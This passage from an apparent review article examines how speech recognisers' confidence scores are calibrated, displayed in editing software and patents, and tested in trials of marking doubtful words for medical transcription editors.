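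Noise increases the share of words that are wrong but score highly. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to recordings and ran them through a medium-sized version of Whisper. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but still scored above 0.7. Few doctors dictate in such conditions, but the figure was still 5.0% when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise.

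Softmax scores can also be too low. Recognisers often choose the best complete sequence rather than the best token at each step, so the final text can include a token that ranked second or third at its step. Jia and Van hamme show that a second choice can't score above 1/2 or a third choice above 1/3, even if later words confirm it. Highlighting these correct tokens would give the editor false alarms.

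### What calibration can and can't fix

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. The developer divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the score for "mildly" falls from 0.84 to 0.63, as the last column of its table shows. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that developers fit the temperature on held-back examples and that scaling doesn't change the network's accuracy. The transcript is still wrong because "mildly" still has the highest score.

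With a threshold of 0.70, the program would now mark "mildly", but also many correct words whose scores had fallen in the same way. The hospital could have got much the same marks by raising the threshold instead of rescaling the scores. Marking depends mostly on whether wrong words score lower than right ones, and temperature scaling barely changes that.

Huo and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They trained a small model to pick out tokens that were probably overconfident, and applied temperature scaling only to those. In heavy noise, the average gap between score and accuracy shrank from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. They also measured the equal error rate, where the percentage of wrong tokens missed equals the percentage of correct tokens flagged. It fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Even with little noise, it was around 25%, which means a program would catch about three-quarters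 of the wrong tokens but also flag about a quarter of the correct ones.

Good calibration is still useful because, if a score of 0.8 means the same thing in every recording, a hospital can set one threshold and keep it.

### Separately trained confidence models

A developer can also train a second model to predict whether each word is right. Li and colleagues ran a finished recogniser on recordings with known transcripts and labelled each output token 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For example, if the speaker said "A B C D" and the recogniser produced "A C C D", the labels were 1, 0, 1, 1. A small network learned to predict these labels from the recogniser's internal state. It added only 0.4% to the recogniser's size, and the spike of errors among high-scoring utterances disappeared.

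Jia and Van hamme built an even smaller model that uses only the scores and rankings from the recogniser's search. On clean audiobook recordings, it cut the average gap between word score and accuracy from 1.67 to 0.35 percentage points, and the gap in the worst-calibrated range of scores from 17.9 to 8.2. However, it was slightly worse than the plain softmax at ranking right words above wrong ones, which would make it slightly less useful for an editor with an adjustable threshold.

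Aggarwal and colleagues improved the ranking by replacing the last layer of a copy of Whisper, so that it reads a finished transcript alongside the audio and scores each word instead of producing text. They measured how well the scores found errors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The area is 1 if the scores separate wrong words from correct ones perfectly, and about equal to the share of words that are wrong if the scores are random.

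| Test recordings | Whisper's word error rate | Softmax | Retrained large Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 10.1% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Dinner-party conversation | 25.5% | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The retrained model beat both the softmax and a conventional confidence model on all nine test sets. It also beat a commercial recogniser's built-in scores, although Aggarwal and colleagues had not trained it on that recogniser's output. Using it means running a second large model, which takes extra time.

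None of these studies tested clinical dictation, and they provide little evidence about accents, since Jia and Van hamme used only the American recordings from a collection with many accents. Their results suggest that a confidence model needs training on speech like the speech it will score. When they tested a model trained on audiobooks on the volunteers' recordings, its scores were off by 18.6 percentage points on average. After training on 20,000 utterances from the new collection, the average error fell to 2.3 points. The test was harsh, because the recogniser got nearly half the words wrong, but a hospital would still have good reason to ask what speech a vendor's confidence model was trained on.

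### Missing words

Li and colleagues, like Jia and Van hamme, left missing words out of their training labels because a missing word has no token to label. A model trained this way can't flag where a word is missing.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR...*, trained a confidence model that also predicts whether the whole utterance is right and how many words are missing before the first word, between each pair of words and after the last. In one example, the recogniser dropped a word and then wrongly produced "absolut". An ordinary confidence model gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, while the new model gave it 0.24. An editor who checked that word might notice the gap beside it. The researchers tested how well the model estimated the error rate of whole utterances, but not how often it located missing words correctly, so its value for highlighting is hard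 to judge.

Even transcripts with high scores can have missing words. Ragni and colleagues selected transcripts of telephone calls by average confidence. Stricter selection at first reduced all kinds of error, but above an average of about 0.8, missing words became more common again. When they used a recogniser trained on telephone speech to transcribe news broadcasts, missing words rose from 8.3% to 19.0%, while substitutions and insertions fell slightly. If unfamiliar speech affected a dictation recogniser in the same way, its transcript could lose many more words without showing many more low scores.

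### Nine recognisers compared

The most useful comparison of current systems is in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025). Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers, producing 810 transcripts. They compared each word with a reference transcript and checked whether its confidence score would have revealed the errors, excluding 7,489 words that the recognisers had missed. They then tested marked transcripts with 36 volunteers.

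For each transcript, they used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. These are the averages:

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
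| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The marks found about half of the errors, but about half of the marked words were correct. More accurate recognisers did not have clearly better confidence scores. AssemblyAI, for example, had the second-lowest error rate but the lowest recall (the share of errors that were marked).

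These results are better than an editing program would achieve in practice, because they use the best threshold for each transcript, and finding it requires knowing which words are wrong. The best threshold varied considerably between recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper, so one fixed setting would have done worse. A hospital that changed recognisers would also have to choose a new threshold. At 0.87, a sensible setting for Speechmatics, AssemblyAI's transcripts would have far more marks than at AssemblyAI's own best threshold of 0.55.

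A hospital could accept a different balance, such as marking fewer words with more certainty. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper's scores on seven Russian lectures. Marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, again not counting missing words. They also tried marking places where two recognisers disagreed, or where Whisper gave a different result on a slowed-down copy of the recording. Neither method reliably beat Whisper's own scores.

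### Counting the marks in one note

The drafts in Zhou's study averaged about 38 errors in 507 words, and about a third of the errors were missing words. A similar draft might have 12 missing words and 26 errors visible in the text, with precision and recall both at one half, close to the averages of Kuhn and colleagues. This example is only illustrative, because the error count and the detection rates come from different recognisers and different kinds of speech.

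The program marks half of the 26 visible errors, or 13. Only half of the marked words are wrong, so it also marks 13 correct words. The other 13 visible errors and all 12 missing words have no mark.

A modern recogniser with an error rate of 2% would make about 10 errors in the same note. The right-hand column covers three such notes so that the counts are whole numbers.

| | One note, 38 errors | Three notes at a 2% error rate |
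|---|---|---|
| All errors | 38 | 30 |
| Missing words | 12 | 10 |
| Errors visible in the text | 26 | 20 |
| Marked words | 26 | 20 |
| Marked errors | 13 | 10 |
| Marked words that are correct | 13 | 10 |
| Unmarked errors | 25 | 20 |

An editor who checked only the marked words would miss about two-thirds of the errors in either case. That would leave 25 errors per note with the older recogniser and about 7 with the newer one, so nearly all of the improvement would come from better recognition. The numbers of marks and unmarked errors also depend on the choice of recogniser. With Rev AI's precision and recall, the first note would have 35 marks and 21 unmarked errors, compared with 20 marks and 29 unmarked errors with AssemblyAI's.

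Precision may be below one half for the more accurate recogniser because there are fewer errors to mark. In the first note, the program marks 13 of roughly 470 correct words, or just under 3%. If it marked the same share of correct words at a 2% error rate, each note would have about 14 false alarms and only three or four marked errors, and precision would drop to around 20%. The results of Aggarwal and colleagues are consistent with this. The softmax scored only 0.20 on the audiobooks, where Whisper got few words wrong, but more than 0.5 on the two harder sets in the table above.

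The count does not separate clinically significant errors from harmless ones. Zhou's drafts had about two clinically significant errors per note, and none of these studies reports whether such errors get lower scores than harmless ones. A plausible substitution such as "mildly" for "markedly" could well score high, because the recogniser uses the surrounding words and both words fit.

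## How doubtful words have been shown to medical editors

After a recogniser scores its confidence in each word, the editing program has to show those scores to the editor in a useful form. Between 1995 and 2007, inventors at several companies proposed different ways to do this. Their patents describe the designs in detail but do not show that any were used. There is much less evidence of what companies sold to hospitals or what transcriptionists saw on their screens.

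### Colours for confidence

A 1995 patent application, *Word tagging and editing system for speech recognition*, is mainly about linking dictated words to their recorded audio. The program gives each word a hidden tag that records where the word begins in the audio file. The tag stays with the word when the user cuts and pastes it, so the user can still select any word and hear it again. Confidence scores are a smaller part of the design. To help with proofreading, the program could query every word below a certain score or show it in a different colour.

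IBM's patent *Speech recognition confidence level display* (US 6,006,183) made the colours the main invention. The display works in four steps:

1. The recogniser sends each word to the editing program with its score.
2. The program compares the score with a threshold, which the user can change.
3. Words above the threshold appear as ordinary text.
4. For a word below it, the program looks up the colour or type style assigned to that range of scores.

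IBM contrasted confidence highlighting with a spelling checker, which has one warning colour because a word is either in its dictionary or not. A recogniser's confidence in a word varies by degree, so the display can use several colours, shades of one colour, or effects such as underlining and blinking.

The patent gives a medical example of an error that is easy to miss, in which "there are no signs of cancer" becomes "there are signs of cancer". The four steps colour only words that the recogniser produced, so they would not mark the missing "no", although IBM presented the invention as a remedy for missing words as well as wrong ones.

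IBM applied for the patent in December 1997 and received it two years later. The European record of *Speech recognition confidence level display* (2000) lists an IBM publication from January 1996, "Proofreading aid for speech dictation systems", so the company was probably working on the problem before then.

AT&T later proposed a plainer display for transcripts of voice messages. Amento, Isenhour and Stead (2007), in *Error Correction In Automatic Speech Recognition Transcripts*, suggested black text for words with a confidence score of at least 0.93 and grey for the rest. The threshold was adjustable, and the program could also divide the doubtful words into up to three bands.

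### Fewer marks, or marks that come and go

Other inventors thought colouring every doubtful word was the wrong approach. Kemp (2004), in *Method processing recognized speech*, described an existing proposal in which the user jumps forward and backward between highlighted words with two keys. He asserted that highlighting had done little to speed up correction, but gave no data.

Kemp's alternative was to mark about 0.5% of the words at a time. The user checks them and corrects any that are wrong. The program then rescores the remaining words based on which of the checked words were right, which mainly improves the scores of words within about three words of a checked one. It keeps marking another 0.5% in this way until its estimate of the remaining error rate is low enough.

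In a 507-word note, the average length in Zhou's study, each round would cover two or three words. The 26 marked words in the previous section's example would take about ten rounds. Working in rounds might suit a long document better than a short note that a doctor wants to sign quickly. The European record of the invention, *Method for correcting a text produced by speech recognition* (2004), shows that Kemp's application became a US patent in 2008.

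*System for correction of speech recognition results with confidence level indication*, a Philips patent application (Stanglmayr, 2006), describes a program for people who correct dictations at a transcription service. Their software already highlighted each word as the recording reached it. Stanglmayr argued that showing all the confidence marks permanently would distract them, so the program would show a word's confidence only while that word was playing. It could also slow the recording down for doubtful passages.

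This design fits back-end dictation, where the editor is supposed to listen to the whole recording anyway. It would be of little help to a doctor who corrects a note from memory, because the marks appear only during playback.

The sentence about the groin mass from the first section shows how much the designs differ. The transcript read "The patient had a grown mass and denies any fever", and the errors were "had" (score 0.81) and "grown" (0.42). The correct words "denies" (0.55), "mass" (0.77) and "any" (0.83) also had fairly low scores. The scores are invented, as are the colours and cut-offs in the first row.

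| Design | What the editor would see |
|---|---|
| IBM, with red below 0.50 and orange from 0.50 to 0.80 | "grown" in red, "denies" and "mass" in orange |
| AT&T, with a threshold of 0.93 | "had", "grown", "mass", "denies" and "any" in grey |
| Kemp, first round | "grown", if it has one of the two or three lowest scores in the note |
| Philips | No marks at first, then a warning and perhaps slower playback at "grown" |

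Only the AT&T setting marks both errors, but it also turns half the sentence grey. With the graded colours, the editor at least knows to start with "grown", but the colours are only as informative as the scores. Because recognisers score so differently, an editor who learned what orange meant with one might have to relearn it with another, and AT&T's threshold of 0.93 would suit some recognisers and be far too high for others. Letting users change the threshold helps only if they can tell which setting is good, and editors notice false alarms much more readily than unmarked errors.

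### Sound, alternatives and gaps

An editor who sees "grown" marked still has to find out what the doctor said. If there is a recording, the quickest way is to play that word, which both the 1995 application and AT&T's design allow.

AT&T's program could also suggest replacements. When the user rested the pointer on a word for about four seconds, a menu listed the other candidates from the recogniser's word confusion network. For "grown", the menu would include "groin" if it was among those candidates. A list like this could be especially useful to a doctor without a recording, who may recognise the right word more easily than recall it. If the right word wasn't on the list, the user had to type it.

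To notice a missing word, the editor needs another cue, such as the marked gaps in Vertanen's program. Kemp's program had a cruder option that might also help. It could mark the words around a doubtful one, up to the whole sentence, because some users prefer to read and correct complete sentences. Someone rereading "there are signs of cancer" in full might remember the "no", but only if another word in the sentence scored low enough to trigger the mark.

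### What medical products showed

The most detailed account of a medical editing screen comes from eScription, a Massachusetts company that sold back-end recognition to hospitals. *Multi-cursor transcription editing* (Chigier, Brody and colleagues, 2013) describes how a transcriptionist works on a draft in software such as the company's EditScript. One cursor is a box that surrounds each word as the recording reaches it. A second cursor shows where typing will go, so the transcriptionist can correct one phrase while listening to the next. A keyboard command moves either cursor to the other's position, and a foot pedal winds the recording back or forward.

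The patent describes no marking of doubtful words. The moving box surrounds right and wrong words alike, so it doesn't show which are doubtful. If the recogniser had dropped a "no", the box would presumably sit on a neighbouring word while the "no" played, and the transcriptionist would have to notice the omission by listening. eScription applied for this patent in 2004, so later versions of EditScript may have marked doubtful words.

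According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the doctors in Zhou's study dictated their 217 notes with Nuance's Dragon Medical 360 | eScription, which the two health systems were using in 2016. This does not establish whether the product's editing screen showed the speech recognizer's confidence.

The evidence for Philips is weaker. The company sold SpeechMagic, a recogniser for medical dictation, and Stanglmayr's design would have suited it. But the application does not show that Philips ever built the display into SpeechMagic or that a transcriptionist used it.

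The best evidence on front-end dictation is still the film of ten Welsh radiologists using a Nuance recogniser, in which a spelling checker produced the red underlining. None of these patents and studies establishes whether M\*Modal, PowerScribe, the front-end versions of Dragon Medical or current ambient scribes display recognition confidence to their users.

Some transcription products outside medicine use graded colours to show confidence. Jennings, in *How do I use Sonix's heatmap to identify potential errors*, explains an optional display in the Sonix editor that makes words lighter as confidence falls. Jennings warns that strong accents can lower the scores of correct words, and recommends the display as a supplement to proofreading. Telestream's *Transcription Review and Editing* describes yellow, orange and red text, along with marks on the recording's timeline. These marks usually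 appear where confidence is low or where the recogniser found alternative words with similar scores. Since ordinary software already has graded colours, a medical vendor could add them without inventing much.

### Deciding whether to show a draft at all

eScription also patented a way to estimate the quality of a whole draft before a transcriptionist saw it. Zimmerman and Zavaliagkos (2011), in *Dictation selection*, start from the observation that some drafts take more work to correct than typing the note from scratch. Their program predicts how much correction a dictation will need, using features such as background noise and the overall quality of the audio. If the prediction is too high, the transcriptionist gets only the recording. The program can even stop recognising a dictation partway through. After each edit, it can compare the draft with the corrected text, count the changes and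 adjust its future predictions.

Nuance patented a method for making a similar choice for individual speakers. *Systems and methods for evaluating speaker suitability* (Lovance and MacGinitie, 2007) describes how to decide whether a person's dictations are worth putting through the recogniser or should go straight to a typist.

A randomised trial gives some idea of why companies wanted to avoid bad drafts. In *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned clinical notes from an endocrinology and a psychiatry division either to ordinary transcription or to staff editing of a speech recogniser's draft. They also assigned the secretaries and transcriptionists at random. The trial covered 2,354 reports, according to *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*.

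Endocrinology secretaries were 87.3% as productive with the recogniser as without it (confidence interval 83.3% to 92.3%). At that rate, a minute of dictation would take them about 15% longer to process. Psychiatry staff also did worse with it. Productivity varied with the dictating doctor, the secretary and the type of note, which fits deciding case by case whether to use a draft.

The review also lists total times for endocrinology that seem to favour the recogniser, at 23.7 minutes against 25.4 for ordinary transcription. Those totals include dictation time. Staff time per minute dictated, which Mohr and colleagues measured, is the fairer test of an editor's productivity.

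Neither the trial's abstract nor the review's entry on it mentions a confidence display. The trial compared editing with typing, using software that is now more than 20 years old, so its result isn't evidence for or against marking doubtful words. It does show that a speech recognition draft can slow a transcriptionist down, though many employers had expected the opposite.

### Blanks and queries

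Long before speech recognisers could score their confidence in each word, transcriptionists left a blank where they were unsure of one. A blank keeps the sentence visibly incomplete until someone supplies the word, whereas a hurried reader can accept a recogniser's guess without thinking, even when it is coloured as doubtful.

Some of the notes that doctors signed in Zhou's study still had blanks. If doctors can overlook a blank, some will probably also overlook a plausible word marked in orange.

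Transcriptionists can also query something they heard clearly. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Adam Flanders recalls relying on "savvy medical transcriptionists" to spot errors and omissions. They flagged the report and sent it back before its release. When radiologists moved to front-end dictation, they had to do this checking themselves.

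Live marks on the screen may not be a welcome replacement. Another radiologist in the article, David Yousem, prefers to finish the whole report without looking at the text so he can keep watching the images. Marks would be useful to someone who works this way only when proofreading the finished report.

### When the doctor says the wrong thing

Some of the errors that transcriptionists query are the doctor's own. *The Human Touch* (Roop, 2015) describes a study by Gary David and colleagues in which 79 experienced transcriptionists recorded the errors they found in 2,391 dictations during one working day. They found about 315 errors per 1,000 dictations. The most common critical errors were wrong patient names, wrong drug names and wrong doses. Common major errors included made-up words and mismatches in a patient's age or gender.

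For inpatient records, the transcriptionists found 153 critical and 403 major errors when they edited a recogniser's text, and 20 and 82 when they typed from the recording. Roop presents this as evidence of a much higher error rate with speech recognition, but the article doesn't give the number of dictations in each group. If the recogniser had handled seven to eight times as many inpatient dictations as the typists, the rate of critical errors would have been about the same.

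It is also unclear how many of these errors the recogniser made. David describes them as mistakes doctors make when dictating, while the president of the transcriptionists' association, interviewed for the same article, calls them speech recognition errors. The counts therefore support the claim that transcriptionists catch serious mistakes better than the claim that one way of working produces more of them.

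Confidence scores do little to catch a doctor's own mistakes. If a doctor means to prescribe 5 mg of a drug but clearly says "50 mg", a good recogniser will write "50 mg" and may score it close to 1, because that is what the doctor said. The word error rate for the sentence is zero, and an editor who replays the audio will hear the same wrong dose. A transcriptionist who knows the usual dose, or notices that the same note says 5 mg two paragraphs earlier, can send the note back with a question.

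## Whether marking made correction faster or more complete

In at least six trials, people checked or corrected a recogniser's output with and without a signal of its confidence. Five used marks on the screen. Four of these found no overall benefit, and the fifth found a 13% gain in speed that may have been due to chance. In the sixth, people noticed errors somewhat more often when doubtful sentences played more slowly. None of the published accounts mentions clinicians or medical transcriptionists among the participants.

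### Finding an error and fixing it

An editor has to find an error before fixing it, and marks can only speed up the finding. If fixing takes up most of the correction time, even perfect marks will barely reduce the total.

Correction was slow in the earliest of these trials. In *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm and Myers (2001) recruited 15 university students and staff, most of whom had never used speech recognition. They read newspaper sentences aloud and then corrected the recogniser's text on a touch screen. They tapped a wrong word and replaced it by saying it again, spelling it aloud, writing it by hand or picking it from a list. The recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong, or roughly five in a typical sentence.

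Each participant corrected transcripts with and without marks. With marks, the program highlighted words with confidence scores below 0.6, and a button took the user to the next highlighted passage. Participants corrected an average of 4.8 words per minute without marks and 4.1 with them. Suhm and Myers concluded that the marks hurt performance, but the difference of 0.7 words per minute was below the 1.2 needed for statistical significance in their test.

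The trial is stronger evidence against a large gain in speed than for a loss. With a margin of error of 1.2 words per minute, the true effect could range from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 0.5. Marks might therefore have made people up to about 10% faster, but probably not more, at least with this recogniser and these correction methods.

How people fixed errors affected their speed much more than marking did. The same participants corrected 6.6 words per minute with a keyboard and mouse, and 2.7 when they could only repeat the words or choose from the list. At 4.8 words per minute, each correction took 12.5 seconds, and participants probably spent much of that handwriting or respelling a word they had already found. Transcriptionists type their corrections, so finding errors probably takes up a larger share of their time, and marks could save them more.

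The high error rate is another reason not to apply this result to current dictation. Vertanen suspects that people who see so many highlights ignore them and check everything. The highlights were also imperfect. Suhm and Myers report that the program classified 89% of words correctly, which would leave about two wrongly labelled words in a typical sentence. They expected perfect highlights to speed people up but had none to test.

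Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, reported a more encouraging result. Their editor highlighted suspect words and had a command that moved the cursor to the next one. In the abstract, they say only that "simple experiments" suggest these functions can be valuable, but Vertanen gives the figures. Participants had to correct every error in sentences with simulated errors, at word error rates between 10% and 19%, and were 13% faster with the highlighting. Endo and colleagues' mathematical model predicted a gain of 46%.

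A 13% gain would be worth having, since it would cut an hour of correction by about seven minutes. But according to Vertanen, Endo and colleagues did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. The trial also required people to correct every error, whereas in ordinary proofreading an editor can save time by checking only the marked words and miss any errors in the rest. This rule makes the speeds fairer to compare, but it also means that the trial can't show whether marks lead people to leave more errors behind.

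In both trials, users could also jump between the marks, so neither trial can separate the effect of the marks from the effect of jumping. Jumping may be more useful than the marks to someone with a keyboard. Vertanen describes related work by Feng and colleagues, who used confidence scores to choose stopping points for people moving through a text by voice. In simulations, navigation took slightly fewer commands with these stops than with stops at regular intervals. Feng's team also tested the confidence-based stops with users, but did not compare them with regular stops.

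### Marks within short passages

Hospitals also need to know whether marking changes how many errors remain. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues measured both speed and remaining errors in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016). Their nine participants were skilled German transcribers with a background in linguistics, German computer science students, and Filipino online workers fluent in English. The material was four English TED talks totalling 48 minutes, and the recogniser had a word error rate of 11.3%.

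A program first picked out 461 short segments in which the recogniser had low confidence. The participants corrected only these, clicking on a segment to hear it. They worked in four different ways, which rotated from segment to segment so that each segment went through all four with different people. These are the average error rates, adjusted for differences between people, talks and segments:

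| Way of working | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Recogniser's text, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Editing the text without marks | 13.1% |
| Editing the text with marks | 13.4% |
| Retyping every word, with the marked text in view | 14.4% |
| Typing every word from the recording alone | 21.2% |

The marks appeared in a second copy of the text above the typing box. This copy was displayed progressively as the audio played, with words colored on a scale from black for high confidence to red for low confidence. The difference between 13.1% and 13.4% was not statistically significant, and the marks had a negligible effect on editing speed.

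Marking could still help in a complete document, despite this result. The program had already used the confidence scores to choose the segments, which averaged about eight words. An editor who will check all eight words anyway gains little from seeing one in red, but would gain more from being directed to the right line of a 500-word note. The marks were also in a second copy of the text, which may have made them less useful because participants had to look away from the words they were editing to see them.

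Retyping took about twice as long as editing but worked better on the worst segments. Sperber and colleagues estimate that it became more accurate than editing once the recogniser got more than 20% to 30% of the words wrong. They think that typing each word keeps people attentive. The marks may also have helped, but there is no way to tell because nobody retyped with unmarked text in view.

Typing from the recording alone was the only method that left more errors than the recogniser had made. This was mostly due to the online workers, who had trouble understanding some of the speech and did better when they started from the recogniser's guess. The paper also cites a study in which professional stenographers said they would rather type from scratch once the recogniser's error rate passed 25%, which is about the rate Suhm and Myers's participants faced.

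The choice of segments worked better than the marks within them. An editor who checked only the chosen segments would have read 53% of the words and come across about nine-tenths of the errors. The skipped segments had an error rate of 2.5%. That might be good enough for a lecture archive, but it looks worse for medical notes, because the transcriptionists in Zhou's study left only 0.4 errors per 100 words, about a sixth of the rate in the segments that Sperber's program skipped.

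### Marks in a complete transcript

Kuhn and colleagues marked doubtful words in the text itself with a wavy red line, like a spelling checker's, and used a much more accurate recogniser. Their 36 participants were students and researchers, all native German speakers. Each corrected Whisper's transcripts of three German recordings of about three minutes. The transcripts had error rates between 5.5% and 6.3%. Each recording played only once, and participants corrected the text while it played.

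There were three versions of the editor, and each participant used all of them, in varying order:

| Version | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|
| No marks | 47% |
| Marks on about 4% of words | 48% |
| Marks on 13% to 21% of words | 45% |

A typical transcript in this collection has 466 words. The sparser setting would mark about 19 of them, or one every nine or ten seconds of audio. The denser setting would mark between 61 and 98, or one every two or three seconds.

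The differences in error removal were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.767). Judging by how much the participants varied, the margin of error on the difference between no marks and sparse marks is about seven percentage points, so the true effect of sparse marks could be anywhere from six percentage points fewer errors removed to eight points more. With about 28 errors in a transcript, the upper end would mean around two extra corrections. A large improvement is very unlikely under these conditions, but a small one is quite possible.

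The trial can't show whether marking saves time, because people had to work at the pace of the recording. Kuhn and colleagues write that marking did not improve the "efficiency" of correction, but they measured how many errors people removed in a fixed time.

Working live could have made the marks either more or less useful. People correcting live can't check every word, so they have more need to be shown where to look. But they also have little time to deal with false alarms and, unlike a transcriptionist with a foot pedal, can't replay a marked word to find out what the speaker said. Kuhn and colleagues expect that marks would also fail to help people who can take their time, since the confidence scores would be no more accurate. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

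With sparse marks, the odds that a participant would change an error were 2.64 times as high if the error was marked. For example, if participants changed 40% of the unmarked errors, they would have changed about 64% of the marked ones. With dense marks, the ratio was only 1.31, which could easily be chance. Dense marks appeared every few seconds, so they gave people little help in deciding where to look.

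The figure of 2.64 probably overstates the effect of the marks. It compares different errors, and a word with a low confidence score may also look odd to a reader, who would have noticed it without the mark. The extra attention to marked errors also did not clearly increase the total number of corrections.

Eighteen participants preferred the sparse marks, 16 preferred no marks and four preferred the dense ones. (These add up to 38, apparently because the two people without a preference each counted towards two versions.) Participants rated the sparse marks 4.1 and the dense ones 3.3 on a scale from 1 ("very irritating") to 7 ("very helpful"). Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating, and seven said they had started to ignore them after a while.

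### Two studies that did not isolate the marks

Two other studies appear in this literature as evidence on marking, but neither can show what the marks contributed.

Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) compared two ways of correcting transcripts of voicemail messages, a menu of suggestions and plain typing. Vertanen points out that they never varied the confidence display. Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless cite the study for the finding that highlighting slightly improved accuracy without changing speed. Participants agreed that the display helped them identify mistakes, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5, but they had nothing to compare it with. Vertanen also cautions that people tend to be polite about a system when its designer is in the room.

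Luz, Masoodian and colleagues (2008), in *Interface design strategies for computer-assisted speech transcription*, tested an editor that offered menus of alternative words, let the user start playback from the text, and used each correction to improve the rest of the transcript. According to Sperber and colleagues, the editor also highlighted doubtful passages, and transcription with it was slightly more accurate but took slightly longer than with a plain text editor. They suggest that highlighting may explain why people missed fewer errors, but the menus or the playback could explain it just as well.

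### Slower playback of doubtful sentences

The Philips patent application from 2006 proposed slowing the recording down at doubtful passages. The closest thing to a test of this idea is Nowrin and Vertanen's *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2025). The study was meant to help people who are blind or can't look at a screen, so a synthetic voice read the recogniser's text back to the speaker. The listener heard the recogniser's mistakes, whereas a transcriptionist using the Philips design would have heard the doctor's recording.

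The 48 participants were online workers, all native speakers of English. Each of them recorded 40 phrases of five to ten words, taken from Twitter, and Google's recogniser transcribed them with a word error rate of 15%. Participants heard each result once and then said whether it matched the phrase they had read. They did ten phrases with each kind of playback:

| Playback | Correct answers | Time to listen and answer |
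|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words per minute) | 80% | 4.52 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words per minute) | 76% | 5.43 seconds |
| Slow only if confidence was low | 85% | 4.85 seconds |
| Normal speed, with a beep first if confidence was low | 79% | 5.42 seconds |

The program slowed the whole phrase, not just the doubtful words. The paper's main claim is a relative gain of 12%, based on 85% versus 76% for playback that was always slow. Few people would choose to slow everything down, so normal speed is the more natural baseline. Compared with normal speed, the relative gain was about 6%, which could have been chance (p = 0.1), and listening and answering took 7% longer.

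Some of the correct answers may have come from the signal alone. In a pilot with 12 other people, the chosen threshold flagged 85% of the phrases that contained an error and 25% of those that did not. Someone who answered "wrong" whenever the voice slowed down could have been right about 80% of the time without listening to the words. But the beep flagged the same phrases, and people did no better with it than at normal speed. Slow speech may have helped by giving people more time to take in the flagged words, but the difference between the slow voice and the beep was not statistically significant either.

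Noticing that a ten-word phrase contains an error is much easier than finding the error in a long note. When Nowrin and Vertanen asked people to point to the errors, they located 49% overall, but only 2% of the words that the recogniser had added. The study had too few errors to compare the four kinds of playback on this measure. Participants could also compare what they heard with a written phrase, which an editor doesn't have. Reading a 507-word note aloud at normal speed would take two and a half minutes, which is a long time to add to every report, though a radiologist who wants to keep watching the images might accept it.

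### No trials in medicine

No published trial appears to have had clinicians or medical transcriptionists correct transcripts with and without confidence marks. Some researchers in health-related fields have tested the marks without involving editors, and others have given editors the marks without testing whether they help.

*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* describes a method that compares the output of several recognisers on recordings of medical teaching and flags the places where they disagree. It flagged 28.6% of the words and caught 93.7% of the errors that one annotator had found. That is a far higher share than Kuhn and colleagues' marks caught, but at that rate a 507-word note would have about 145 flagged words. Kuhn's participants already found marks on 13% to 21% of the words excessive, so an editor might soon ignore this many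 flags.

Two research groups built confidence marking into tools that their staff use. *The California Cognitive Assessment Battery (CCAB)* describes a program for checking transcripts of spoken answers in cognitive tests. The program can jump straight to low-confidence words, which the paper says speeds up the review. *The Evolution of an Innovative Online Task* describes a tool for assessing how well children retell a story. The tool shows words with confidence below 80% in yellow and those below 60% in red. The paper reports that automatic transcription greatly reduced the work, but this refers to the whole system, not the colours.

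The lack of professional transcriptionists in the trials matters because professionals correct far more errors than the people who took part. Kuhn's participants removed about half of the errors and Sperber's about a quarter, while the transcriptionists in Zhou's study removed 94%. Those transcriptionists were trained, knew the vocabulary and could replay the audio as often as they wanted. It is hard to say whether marks would help such people more or less. They would need less help with obvious errors, but some of the errors they miss despite careful listening might have low confidence scores and so be marked.

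Even a valuable improvement would be hard to detect in trials of this size. If marks had halved the number of errors that Zhou's transcriptionists left, the share of errors removed would have risen from 94% to 97%. That three-point difference is well within the margin of error of Kuhn's trial. Professionals may vary less than students, which would make the margin smaller, but nobody has measured this.

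Practice could also change the result. Kuhn's participants spent about nine minutes correcting text in total. A transcriptionist who used the same recogniser every day might learn which marks to check, or might stop noticing them, as some of Kuhn's participants did within minutes. Suhm and Myers found that one experienced user corrected 6.8 words per minute with speech and pen, against an average of 4.8. Experience with the editor therefore seems to have mattered more in their trial than any effect of marking.

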